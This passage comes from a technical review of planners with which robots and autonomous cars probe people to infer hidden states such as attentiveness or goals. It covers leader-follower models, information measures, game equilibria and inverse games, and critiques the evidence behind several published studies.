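A dish took 18.7 steps on average when nobody made a wrong move. Bayesian Delegation, an existing method, updates its belief from its observations and helps with the most likely dish, without trying to provoke revealing actions. The full planner typically made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle, earlier than the others.

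The full planner's large lead over information-gain maximisation does not show that information gain is a bad way to choose probes, because the two planners differ in how they treat the task as well as in how they measure information. Ghose and colleagues adapted the information-gain planner from the driving work of Sadigh and colleagues and gave it the same four-move horizon as the full planner. It also rewarded actions that suited the most likely dish, so it acted on early guesses that were often wrong, for example by fetching an onion for a smoothie. The full planner combined belief change with generality, a term favouring actions that would help whatever the dish. The experiment did not include a planner combining information gain with generality, which would have separated the two effects. An ablation, in which the researchers removed one term of the full planner at a time, suggests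 that generality matters a great deal. The robot predicted the dish well with generality alone and poorly with belief change alone, although it wasted more steps with generality alone.

A hide-and-seek experiment tests the disagreement measure more directly. A seeker robot tries to catch a hider that follows one of six to eight secret routes and swerves away whenever it sees the seeker. Ghose and colleagues computed M in advance for every cell of the map. The seeker drives the hider toward a cell with high disagreement, then slips out of sight so that the hider resumes its route and reveals which route it is following. In four simulated environments, with 20 games per method in each, this seeker caught the hider sooner than a seeker that explored at random and one that only chased the hider. With real wheeled robots, it needed 27 steps on average, versus about 66 for random exploration and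 51 for chasing. The experiment did not include an information-gain planner, and its main measure, time to catch, reflects pursuit as well as inference.

So far, the experiments show that the planner works when its response model is right, because the cooks and hiders all behaved in ways that matched the model. The simulated cooks followed the same task structures used to generate the network's training data, and the simulated hiders drew their routes from the seeker's own bank. On the real robots, one of the researchers played the cook in two demonstrations and steered the hider along a route from the bank. Ghose and colleagues state that they assume people make no mistakes and never change goals, and that neither side can skip a turn.

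Unexpected actions can cause more trouble for a policy bank than for a reward-based model. The exponential formula in a reward-based model gives a slightly bad action a slightly lower probability, but a bank gives zero probability to any action that none of its policies take. If no listed policy for parfait ever adds salt, the robot permanently rules out parfait when the person absent-mindedly adds a pinch. A designer can prevent this by mixing in a small chance of a random action. With a 5% chance spread over 20 actions, a slip that the true goal's policies never make, but that a rival goal's policies make half the time, still shifts the odds by about 190 to 1 toward the rival. The robot can recover, but only after the person has taken several steps that clearly favour the true goal.

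## Leader-follower models: the person answers the robot's plan

The response models described so far predict a person's next action from the situation and the robot's current action. But people also respond to what they expect the robot to do next. A driver may brake for a car drifting toward their lane if they expect it to keep coming, but hold speed if they expect it to straighten up. To simulate a driver's response to a nudge, a planner therefore needs some assumption about what the driver expects the robot to do.

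### Cutting off the chain of mutual prediction

Working out those expectations can go on forever. The driver's choice depends on the car's next move, which depends on what the car predicts the driver will do, which depends on what the driver expects of the car. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, first writes the encounter as a two-player game in which neither side knows the other's reward function, then gives two reasons for not solving it. The game is intractable when states and actions are continuous, and people in everyday tasks tend not to play Nash equilibria, in which each side's strategy is the best answer to the other's. She replaces the game with a simpler assumption. The robot settles on a plan, and the person knows the plan and picks the best answer to it, without trying to change it. Economists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game:

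u_H*(u_R, θ) = argmax_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H, θ)

u_R* = argmax_{u_R} Σ_θ b(θ) · R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R, θ))

Here u_R and u_H are sequences of actions over the whole planning horizon, and R_H and R_R are the total rewards along them. The first line is an ordinary optimisation because the robot's plan is fixed. Solving the second line means searching over robot plans and solving the first line again for each one. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) describes the same two-level problem and points out that the person and the robot act simultaneously in practice, although the model has them take turns.

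Assuming that the person responds to the robot's plan gives the robot an advantage it may not have. Suppose a robot car and a driver approach a gap that fits only one of them. Each gets −20 for a collision, +10 for going first and 0 for giving way. If the robot plans to go, the driver's best response is to give way, so the planner always chooses to go. A real driver who has also decided to go first will not give way.

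The leader-follower model also gives the driver too much information. Sadigh and colleagues model the person as knowing the robot's actions in advance. If the robot plans to hold its lane for one second and cut in during the next, the modelled attentive driver starts braking in the first second, before there is anything to see, but a real attentive driver does not. If the belief update relies on the same prediction, the robot then mistakes the lack of braking for distraction. A short planning horizon limits the error because the modelled driver foresees less of what the robot will do.

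### The gradient of the best response

To improve a plan step by step, the planner has to know how the driver's answer changes when the plan changes slightly. At the driver's best answer, the slope of R_H is zero:

∂R_H/∂u_H (u_R, u_H*(u_R)) = 0

This is true for every plan, so the left side stays at zero as u_R varies. Differentiating it with respect to u_R gives

∂²R_H/∂u_H² · ∂u_H*/∂u_R + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

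and therefore

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

This technique, implicit differentiation, gives the slope of the best answer without needing a formula for that answer. Sadigh and colleagues write the inverse on the right of the product. The order doesn't matter with a single action, but with several, this order works only if the matrices are transposed, so an implementer should check the dimensions.

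For a small example, let u_R be how many metres the robot intrudes into the lane and u_H how hard the driver brakes, in m/s². The driver dislikes braking, but also dislikes braking less than the intrusion calls for, which is 4 m/s² per metre:

R_H = −½ u_H² − ½ w (4u_R − u_H)²

The weight w expresses how much the driver cares about avoiding a collision. The second derivative with respect to u_H is −(1 + w) and the mixed derivative is 4w, so braking rises by 4w/(1 + w) for every metre of intrusion. This is 3 m/s² per metre for an attentive driver with w = 3 and 0.8 m/s² per metre for a distracted driver with w = 0.25. The difference in braking between the two drivers grows by 2.2 m/s² with each metre, which is why an information-seeking planner intrudes further.

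The gradient of the robot's own reward then has two parts:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂u_H*/∂u_R)ᵀ · ∂R_R/∂u_H

The robot's plan has a direct effect and an effect through the driver's response. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle leaves out the second effect, so in its calculations a nudge never changes what anyone else does.

The formula saves a lot of computation. A plan of five steps, each with a steering and an acceleration value, contains ten numbers. Estimating the gradient by changing each number in turn would require solving the driver's problem ten more times for every hidden state, whereas implicit differentiation requires solving one system of linear equations. The nested optimisation still takes a lot of computation. Sadigh and colleagues describe their planner as close to real time, and *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025)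 argues that it handles only one person and scales poorly to groups.

The derivation requires a smooth reward and a best response that is not at a limit. If a driver is already braking as hard as the car allows, a further intrusion changes nothing, yet the formula still predicts more braking. Sadigh and colleagues avoid this by writing the limits on steering and acceleration into the reward as features, which keeps the problem unconstrained. The best response can still change abruptly, however. Some attentive drivers slow down when a car nudges in, and others speed up to get past it. If a slightly larger nudge makes speeding up the better choice, the best response jumps, and a gradient computed on one side of the jump does not capture it.

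### The 2016 driving planner

Sadigh and colleagues built their planner around this gradient. To learn the driver's reward, they collected demonstrations in a driving simulator with several autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes. They fitted the reward as a weighted sum of features by inverse reinforcement learning. The features cover control limits, staying on the road and near the centre of the lane, speed, and distance from other cars, with a bell-shaped penalty around each car. Because the other cars kept to their routes whatever the driver did, the demonstrations contain no negotiation over a gap.

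This procedure yields one typical driver. Sadigh and colleagues created a distracted driver by lowering the weights on the collision-avoidance features by hand, rather than fitting them to data from distracted people. The paper describes how to do that fitting, which requires collecting demonstrations along with a direct measurement of the hidden state. The difference between the two drivers' weights determines how informative a probe looks. In the braking example, setting the distracted driver's w to 1 instead of 0.25 raises their predicted braking from 0.8 to 2 m/s² per metre and cuts the difference between the drivers from 2.2 to 1.

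At each step, the planner looks for the sequence of robot actions that maximises the expected fall in entropy plus λ times the task reward. In this paper, a larger λ means less probing, the reverse of the convention used earlier. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment and kept the task reward partly so that the car would keep avoiding collisions while it probed. The planner searches with L-BFGS, a standard gradient method, and averages the gradient over hidden states, weighted by the current belief. The information-gain baseline in the cooking task of Ghose and colleagues did not model the cook as best-responding to the robot, so its poor results are not evidence against the leader-follower assumption.

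The planner produced a different probe in each of three scenarios, though nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. On a highway, the robot nudged toward the next lane when the driver was in it, and braked slightly when the driver was behind it in the same lane. At an intersection, it inched forward. A passive version of the robot, which avoided collisions and updated its belief from whatever it observed, stayed in its lane on the highway and stood still at the intersection. In simulation, the active robot's belief was more accurate in every scenario, and the passive robot sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and vice versa. The simulated drivers maximised exactly the rewards that the planner assumed, so this comparison tests the optimisation but not the driver model.

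### The eight-person study

To test the driver model, Sadigh and colleagues recruited eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, two women and six men, to drive in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant encountered both the active and the passive robot, once while attentive and once while distracted, and the order of the four conditions varied between participants. The researchers asked participants to watch the road and avoid collisions in the attentive condition, and had them play a game on a mobile phone in the distracted condition.

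The robot's probability of "attentive" averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, so its belief tracked the driver's state. These averages combine the active and passive robots, so they do not measure what probing added. The interaction between robot type and driver state, which tests the effect of probing, was significant (F = 1444.8). The active robot gave "attentive" a higher probability than the passive robot did when the driver was attentive, and a lower one when the driver was distracted (p < 0.0001 for both contrasts). The paper plots the four conditions over time but does not state their averages.

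In the recorded trajectories, attentive drivers kept a larger distance from a car that nudged in or braked, and slowed at the intersection when the robot inched forward. Attentive and distracted drivers behaved much more alike with the passive robot. When the driver seemed distracted, the active robot returned to its own lane, braked less, and at the intersection stopped or even backed up.

A study this small can support a claim about whether probing helps, but not about how reliably it works. If probing were useless, the chance of it appearing to help with all eight people would be below 1%. But even if the robot had classified all eight correctly, the true error rate among similar drivers could be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. The very large F values don't change this. They probably come from treating many moments of the same drive as independent observations, even though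 the robot computes each belief from the last.

The study also does not establish why the active robot did better. It was compared only with a robot that did not probe, so a car that nudged on a fixed schedule, without a response model, might have done as well. Attentive participants were also told to avoid collisions, which is close to the behavior the attentive reward predicts. People who are attentive but in a hurry might have looked distracted. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people accept being probed, and that estimating the hidden state is not the final goal.

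*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a journal version that merges the probing work with a companion study, measures how active estimation affects the robot's actual reward. It reports that active estimation improves efficiency as well as accuracy, and it extends probing from driving style to people's intentions. In the companion study, where the driver's reward is known in advance, a robot that planned around the driver's best response was more efficient than one that treated the driver as a moving obstacle. It could also aim for a particular reaction, for example by reversing at an intersection so that the other car would go first.

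These gains may shrink with repeated use. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* uses the leader-follower planner as its baseline and reports that the robot's influence over people, both online and in person, declined over time. A model fitted to first encounters would then overestimate how strongly a driver reacts to later nudges and how much the robot can learn from those reactions.

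### Exact responses in the simulation, noisy ones in the update

The 2016 planner simulates exact best responses but updates its belief with the noisy-rational model. This shortcut lets the planner follow only one reaction per type, but it gives the wrong information gain.

Suppose attentive drivers brake at 90% of nudges, distracted drivers brake at 40%, and the robot assigns each type a probability of one half. An attentive driver's best response is to brake and a distracted driver's is to hold speed, so the shortcut simulates only those two cases. If the driver brakes, the probability of "attentive" becomes 0.9/1.3 = 0.69, with an entropy of 0.89 bits. If the driver holds speed, it becomes 0.1/0.7 = 0.14, with an entropy of 0.59 bits. The shortcut weights the two cases equally because the two types are equally likely, and it predicts an information gain of 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 bits. But drivers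 brake 65% of the time overall, and braking is the less informative reaction. Weighting the cases by 0.65 and 0.35 gives a gain of 0.21 bits.

The error can go either way:

| P(brake), attentive / distracted | Starting belief in "attentive" | Best responses | Gain by shortcut (bits) | Gain over all reactions (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.5 | brake / hold | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.5 | brake / brake | 0.03 | 0.09 |
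| 0.45 / 0.05 | 0.9 | hold / hold | −0.17 | 0.05 |

When both types have the same best response, the shortcut never simulates the rarer reaction, which may be the one that tells the types apart. In the last row, it predicts that the probe will make the robot less certain on average, which is impossible in a consistent calculation.

With continuous actions, the shortcut biases the planner toward bold probes, which separate the types' responses more widely. In one example, two types are equally likely at the start, and their braking follows bell curves of equal width. When the centres are one standard deviation apart, the shortcut predicts a gain of 0.04 bits, while the full average is 0.16. When they are three standard deviations apart, the shortcut predicts 0.91 bits, while the full average is 0.76. Tripling the separation therefore multiplies the shortcut's predicted gain by about 21, but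 the full average by less than five. No choice of λ corrects this, because λ rescales all the gains by the same factor.

Simulating several reactions for each type, weighted by their probabilities, would fix this problem but add more branches to compute. Implementers should also check the normalisation, because the paper gives the likelihood only as proportional to the exponential of the reward. The constant has to make the probabilities sum to one separately for each hidden state. Otherwise, the distracted type would gain probability after any close pass, whatever the driver did, because its low collision weights give a smaller penalty for being close to another car.

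### Learning a noisy follower's costs

Modeling the follower as noisy in both the simulation and the update removes the inconsistency. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (2023), the robot leads and infers which of a finite list of hypotheses best explains a boundedly rational follower. The paper contrasts this with earlier methods that question people who volunteer informative answers. A driver competing for a gap has no reason to volunteer them. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to continuous hidden states. Its follower chooses by the noisy-rational formula, with the reward replaced by the negative of a cost J_H that depends on θ.

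Instead of entropy, they measure what a robot action reveals by its Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probability p of the reactions changes when θ changes a little:

F(u_R | θ) = E[ (∇_θ log p) (∇_θ log p)ᵀ ] = β² · Cov(∂J_H/∂θ)

The expectation and covariance are over the follower's reactions to u_R. The second form follows from the exponential and means that a robot action is informative if the reactions it provokes differ in how strongly their cost depends on θ. When θ has several components, F is a matrix, and the robot needs a single number to maximise. Chen and colleagues consider its trace, its determinant and its smallest eigenvalue. Maximising the smallest eigenvalue focuses on the direction the robot knows least about. They call maximising the trace A-optimality and equate it with minimising total variance. A-optimality normally means minimising the trace of the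 inverse matrix, which can select a different action when θ has more than one component.

In each round of the learning algorithm, the robot picks the action with the highest information at its current estimate of θ, and the follower responds. The robot then re-estimates θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes all the reactions so far most probable.

A one-dimensional case shows what such a robot does. Let J_H = ½ θ u_H² + r u_R u_H. The reaction is then Gaussian with mean −r u_R/θ and variance 1/(βθ), and the Fisher information is

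F = β r² u_R² / θ³ + 1 / (2θ²)

The information gained grows with the square of the robot's action, so a robot that plans only to gain information takes the largest action it can. In traffic, it intrudes as far as the constraints permit.

Chen and colleagues also give a version for a robot that has its own costs. The robot minimises the expected cost minus ρ times the information, and ρ shrinks toward zero over the rounds. In their suggested schedule, ρ also drops to almost nothing whenever two successive estimates are close. For quadratic costs, they prove that the robot's actions converge to the Stackelberg equilibrium, the plan it would choose if it knew θ.

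Their main theorem is a consistency result: as the number of rounds grows, the probability that the estimate is off by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. It requires the following:

- The robot knows the form of the cost function and the value of β, and θ never changes.
- The true θ lies inside a bounded, convex set of candidates, and the costs and their derivatives satisfy certain bounds.
- Any two values of θ lead to different reaction probabilities at every action the robot might take.

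The condition on reaction probabilities is the hardest to accept for a car. Attentive and distracted drivers may behave identically as long as the robot stays in its lane, which is why the robot needs to probe. If every action distinguished the candidates, a robot acting at random would also find the right θ eventually. The theorem therefore shows that choosing actions for their information does no harm in the long run, and the argument for choosing them has to be that the robot finds θ faster.

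The printed proof also has two gaps. It applies a law of large numbers for independent observations, although each robot action depends on earlier reactions. It then applies a limit proved for a fixed θ to an estimate of θ that changes with the data. Standard tools, such as laws of large numbers for dependent sequences, can probably close both gaps.

The evidence on how quickly the robot learns comes from simulation. The robot and the follower each choose two numbers per round, three cost parameters are unknown, and β is 1. In 50 runs of 20 rounds, all three information criteria produced estimates with lower variance than random actions did. In 300 runs of 100 rounds, Chen and colleagues compared the cost-aware version with a robot that simply minimised its estimated cost. The cost-aware robot was closer to the equilibrium early on, and its estimates at round 20 varied much less, but later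 the two performed about equally well. The simulated follower always behaved as the robot's model assumed, with the correct β. The exploration weight started at 40 million, which gives an idea of how much its tuning depends on the units of cost and information. Chen and colleagues have no theory for a finite number of rounds, which matters for a merging car because it gets only a few reactions from each driver.

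### Probing by information radius

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, choose the action that most challenges the robot's current belief. They measure the challenge by the information radius, also called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, between the belief b now and the predicted belief b′ at the end of the plan. With m as the average of the two beliefs, it equals

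D(b, b′) = H(m) − ½ H(b) − ½ H(b′)

It is zero if the belief does not change and never exceeds 1 bit.

The information radius rewards a large change in the robot's belief, even if the robot becomes no more certain. If the belief in "attentive" moves from 0.9 to 0.1, the information gain is zero because the entropy is unchanged, but the information radius is 0.53 bits. If the belief moves from 0.9 to 0.99, the information gain is 0.39 bits and the information radius is only 0.03 bits. A robot that maximises the radius therefore puts more effort into finding out that it is wrong than into confirming that it is right. Like the 2016 planner, this one simulates exact best responses but updates the belief with a noisy-rational likelihood, so its predictions contain the same kind of error.

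The simulations show that a robot can badly underestimate a driver's desired speed if it only watches. In one, a driver who would like to travel at 25 m/s follows a robot car moving at 20 m/s. The robot considers 30 possible desired speeds, all equally likely at first, and alternates between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing. After 50 seconds, its most probable value was 23.56 m/s. A robot that only watched settled on 19.86 m/s, because a driver stuck behind a car at 20 m/s looks like a driver who is content with that speed. If the robot steers drivers into the inner lane only when their estimated desired speed is above 23 m/s, only the probing robot would act. When it did, the driver's speed rose by 20%.

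In a second scenario, the robot estimated the gap the driver likes to keep. After 70 seconds, the probing robot's best estimate was 48 m and the passive robot's was 109 m. Wang, Lyu and Dolan compare these values with an average gap of 42 m on a US highway at similar speeds. The formula that controls the simulated driver gives a desired gap of 32 m when both cars travel at 20 m/s, so even the probing robot's estimate was 50% larger than that.

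The simulated driver follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how cars follow one another, rather than the reward the robot assumes. This makes the test harder than if the driver and planner shared a model, and the mismatch may explain why probing stopped short of the true speed. But the paper reports only one setting with one simulated driver for each scenario, and it compares probing only with a passive robot. The results support probing over watching, but they don't show whether the information radius is a better target than entropy.

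### Drivers who expect to go first

All these planners assume that the robot leads. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) makes the driver's role part of the hidden state. In this model, a follower doesn't know the leader's plan, so they judge each of their own plans by the worst thing the leader could do and choose the best, which usually means giving way. A leader assumes that the other car is such a follower and picks the best plan against it. Both drivers can believe they are leading, a conflict that the basic leader-follower model leaves out.

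The robot infers whether the other driver is leading or following by predicting their car's position and speed in each role. The closer a prediction is to what the robot observes, the more probability that role gains. The simulated driver makes the same kind of inference about the robot and, if it concludes that the robot is leading, switches to following with probability p. The planner plans five seconds ahead and allows for one such switch partway through, which gives two possible roles before the switch and two after. It chooses among 11 candidate trajectories and requires at least a 98% probability of keeping a safe distance.

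The robot's early movements can thus change θ as well as reveal it, whereas most probing planners assume that the robot cannot change it. But as printed, the objective optimises one sequence of robot actions across all the branches and contains no information bonus. For the reason given earlier about fixed sequences, learning the driver's role has no value under this objective, so the robot would push early only to influence the driver.

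He and colleagues simulated an intersection where whoever reaches the line first has the right of way, with 1,000 runs per setting. When both cars used the basic role model, a driver who started as leader went first every time. With the new planner, the robot went first in 87.8% of such runs. The results depend heavily on the value of p that the robot assumes:

| Driver's starting role | Actual p | Assumed p | Robot goes first |
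|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 | 1 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.3 | 1 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Follower | 1 | 1 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 0.3 | 1 | 96.6% |
| Follower | 1 | 0.95 | 38.9% |

The collapse between 0.98 and 0.95 comes from the safety requirement. At 0.95, the robot expects 5% of drivers to refuse to give way, which exceeds the 2% risk it may take, so it stops trying to persuade them.

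Overestimating p hurt performance much less, and no run in any setting ended in a collision or broke the safe distance. One likely reason is that the simulated driver can reconsider repeatedly. With p = 0.3, only 17% of simulated drivers would still insist on leading after five chances to switch. No people took part. The lowest willingness He and colleagues tried was 0.3, so they did not test a driver who never gives way.

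## Game equilibria: the person and the robot anticipate each other

A leader-follower planner works poorly when the driver also expects to lead. In a Nash equilibrium, neither party leads, and each party's strategy is a best response to the other's. A planner can use the person's equilibrium strategy as a response model.

### Dynamic games and feedback strategies

In a dynamic game, both parties' actions change a shared state x over time, and each party i accumulates a cost:

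x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_R, u_H)

J_i = Σ_t g_i(x_t, u_R, u_H; θ_i), for i = R (robot) and H (human)

A feedback strategy γ_i is a rule that gives party i's action for every time and state. The pair (γ_R*, γ_H*) is a feedback Nash equilibrium if no alternative γ_R or γ_H lowers the cost of the party who switches to it:

J_R(γ_R*, γ_H*) ≤ J_R(γ_R, γ_H*)

J_H(γ_R*, γ_H*) ≤ J_H(γ_R*, γ_H)

These inequalities must hold from every time and state onward, including states that the two strategies would never reach by themselves. Probing depends on this requirement because a nudge often takes the car into such a state, and the planner has to predict what the driver does there.

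*Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) contrasts this with an open-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each party sees only the initial state and fixes a whole sequence of actions. The driver then cannot react to a nudge, so within such a plan, probing reveals no more than watching does. In a feedback equilibrium the driver does react, but one step late, because both parties act at the same moment and the driver can respond to the robot's nudge only after it has changed the state.

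### Approximating an equilibrium

Computing a global Nash equilibrium is intractable for most games with cars in them. The exception is a game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which a computer can solve exactly by working backward from the last time step. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, solve a series of these easy games to approximate a hard one:

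1. Guess a strategy for each party and simulate the trajectory (x̂, û) that results.
2. Near that trajectory, replace the dynamics with a linear approximation and each cost with a quadratic one.
3. Solve this simpler game. The solution for each party has the form u_i = û_i − P_i (x − x̂) − α_i.
4. Apply only a small fraction of the shift α_i, because a full step often leads to states where the approximations fail. Repeat from the simulation until the trajectory stops changing.

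The useful output for a probing planner is the matrix P_H, which describes how the person's action changes when a nudge pushes the state off the expected path.

The method has weaker guarantees than its single-agent counterpart. A single-agent solver can check that every step lowers the cost, but in a game, a step that lowers one party's cost may raise another's, so there is no such check and no proof of convergence. If the method does converge, the result is an exact equilibrium of the last simplified game but may not be even a local equilibrium of the original one, because the approximation omits some effects of one party's actions on another's costs.

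The method is fast, however. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues solved an intersection game with two cars and a pedestrian in under 0.25 seconds. A small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people updated its solution in under 50 milliseconds. They caution that in the model everyone shares the work of avoiding a collision, so the robot may leave less room than a conventional planner would.

### One merge, two equilibria

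In the earlier example of a gap that fits only one car, each party gets −20 for a crash, +10 for going first and 0 for yielding. Suppose instead that the human driver is either patient and gets only 5 for going first, or hurried and gets 15. Under the leader-follower model, both types yield to a robot that has committed to going, because yielding is better for them than crashing. The robot's probe therefore gets the same reaction from both types and provides 0 bits of information about which type the driver is.

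The game without a leader has two equilibria in which neither player randomises: either the robot goes and the driver yields, or the reverse. Both remain possible after a small nudge that the robot can still take back. If half of all drivers follow each equilibrium without error, the driver's reaction to the nudge reveals which one they are following, which gives the robot 1 bit of information. Merging without seeing the reaction would be worth −5 on average, while seeing it first would raise the expected value to 5.

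From that bit, the robot learns which convention the driver is following, but not whether the driver is patient or hurried, because both types go in one equilibrium and yield in the other. The gain also depends on how far the robot intrudes. If it goes so far that it can no longer stop, the only equilibrium left is one in which every driver yields, so the gain falls back to 0.

In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses at random whether to go or yield. When both value going first at 10, each goes with probability one third, which makes the other indifferent between going and yielding, and they crash one time in nine. Because the choices are random, a driver's reaction to one nudge does not help predict the reaction to the next.

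Anticipation can also make a probe uninformative. Suppose drivers learn that the robot always nudges, then merges if they yield and backs off if they don't. Any driver who holds their ground keeps the gap, so all drivers hold. The robot can then no longer tell drivers apart by their reactions, and the nudge is worth 0 instead of 5. The earlier proof that information never has negative value assumes a fixed response model, so it does not cover people who adapt to being probed.

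### Inferring which equilibrium people are using

One reason Dragan gives for avoiding full games is that they can have several equilibria. Even a robot that could compute them all would not know which one the person was using. The solver returns only one answer, which depends on the starting guess, so a single run does not reveal the others. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues ran their solver from 500 random starts on a game in which three people swap places in a narrow hallway. Nearly all the runs settled into one of three patterns, which differ in who makes room for whom. If a designer runs the solver once from a default guess, that guess determines which convention the robot assumes the person will follow.

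Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) treat the equilibrium itself as the hidden state in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*. With two people crossing paths, they found two equilibria, one for each order of passing, and whoever went first had a slightly lower cost. With three people, they found eight equilibria, six for the different orders of passing and two in which everyone circles the same way.

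Their robot solves the game from 50 random starting guesses and gives each solution a weight. At every step, it compares the observed state with each solution's prediction and multiplies that solution's weight by a bell-shaped function of the error. It also merges solutions that have converged to the same trajectory. The robot then plays its own part in the most probable equilibrium. An equilibrium that none of the 50 guesses leads to can never gain weight, so the guesses have to cover every convention people might use.

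In 100 simulated encounters among three parties, this approach lowered everyone's costs compared with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and stuck to it. That is a weak baseline, and the simulated people were following equilibria of the robot's own game. The planner ran in close to real time with three parties, but with five, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average.

This robot acts as though the most probable equilibrium were certain, which is certainty equivalence applied to conventions, so it does not probe. Planning for several possibilities at once is more cautious. In *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025), a car that planned against a distribution of other drivers' intended speeds kept a larger minimum distance than one that planned against only the likeliest speeds, over 500 simulations in each of two traffic scenarios.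 But planning more cautiously in this way doesn't make the robot seek information either.

### Fitting a game to recorded behaviour

So far the costs have been known. An inverse game estimates them by searching for the parameters whose equilibrium best reproduces the observed trajectories. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) states it as a constrained maximum-likelihood problem:

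maximise p(y | x, u) over θ, x and u, subject to (x, u) being a Nash equilibrium of the game with parameters θ

Here y stands for the recorded observations, which may be noisy or incomplete. An older approach substitutes the recorded trajectory into the optimality conditions and picks the θ that violates them least. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024) points out that this requires a full record of every player's states and actions, which a car rarely has. The newer approach estimates the missing states together with the costs, but it has to solve the game again for each θ it tries.

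*Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) extends the exponential model of Ziebart and colleagues to several players, with versions for open-loop and feedback equilibria.

Even perfect recordings may not determine θ. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) notes that identifying the true parameters requires a one-to-one match between parameters and equilibria, which can fail even when every game has a unique equilibrium. In the merge, the equilibrium "robot first" exists for any driver who prefers yielding to a crash. We therefore cannot tell from a thousand recordings of drivers yielding whether the crash penalty is 20 or 200, or whether a driver is patient or hurried. Multiple equilibria add another error. If the recorded driver went first but the solver finds the equilibrium in which they yield, the fit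 will distort the driver's costs to explain a difference that is only one of convention.

Maximum likelihood also returns a single estimate, whereas a probing planner needs a belief. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) forms a belief by computing an equilibrium trajectory for each hypothesis about the person's intent and centring a Gaussian on each predicted next position. The hypothesis whose Gaussian gives the observed position the highest density gains the most probability. The width of the Gaussians has the same role as β, so Gaussians that are too narrow make the robot overconfident after a single reaction.

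### When the person is also learning about the robot

A standard inverse game assumes that the players know each other's objectives, but a driver who meets a robot car for the first time has to guess the robot's. Suppose a driver's braking, in m/s², equals their caution multiplied by how pushy they believe the robot to be. The driver's caution is 1.5, the robot's true pushiness is 2, and the driver believes it to be 1, so they brake at 1.5. A robot that assumes the driver knows its true pushiness will divide the observed braking by 2 and estimate the driver's caution as 0.75, half its true value.

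To remove this bias, the robot in Soltanian and Zhang's *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (2025) estimates both the person's parameters and what the person currently believes about the robot's parameters. It predicts the person's action from these estimates, then updates both. The robot must know how the person learns and what they believed at the start. Two robots can agree on these in advance, but a designer would have to estimate them for people. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) addresses the same problem for an outside observer, who uses a recording to infer what each party wanted and what each thought the others wanted.

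Soltanian and Zhang's robot can also add a penalty proportional to the squared error in the other party's estimate of the robot. It then chooses actions that make its own intentions clear, whereas a probe is meant to reveal the other party's.

### Limited depth of reasoning

Equilibrium requires each party to predict the other correctly, and people in experiments often don't reason that far. Level-k models cut the chain short. A level-0 driver does not think strategically, a level-1 driver responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 driver responds to a level-1 opponent. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans’ Latent States*, use a noisy version called quantal level-k:

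P(u_H | x, k, β) ∝ exp(β · Q_k(x, u_H))

Q_k is the total reward the person expects from u_H if the robot plays at level k − 1. The hidden state is the pair θ = (k, β), where k is at most 2 and β is 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

In the merging task, a level-0 driver treats other cars as static obstacles. A level-1 driver expects the other car to ignore them, so they are cautious and yield. A level-2 driver expects the other car to be cautious, so they push ahead. Two level-1 drivers can deadlock, each waiting for the other, while two level-2 drivers may crash. Each type has a single predicted policy, so the planner doesn't have to choose among equilibria, and a nudge can distinguish level-1 drivers, who yield, from level-2 drivers, who don't. However, drivers in this model don't revise their expectations, so a level-2 driver keeps expecting a cautious robot no matter how boldly it behaves.

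Tian and colleagues compute the policies in advance for a grid of about 350,000 states. While driving, the planner searches over sequences of eight half-second actions and limits the total collision risk to 5%. Because these sequences are fixed, the search would give no value to observing the driver's future reactions. The planner therefore adds an information bonus weighted in proportion to the current entropy over the driver's type, so the bonus fades as the robot becomes more certain of that type. The planner runs eight times a second on a laptop.

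In simulations against level-1 and level-2 drivers, the planner with the probing bonus merged faster on average than the same planner without it. Both avoided collisions and deadlocks in more than 95% of runs, so probing made no clear difference to the success rate. A leader-follower planner did noticeably worse against level-2 drivers, who did not yield as its model predicted.

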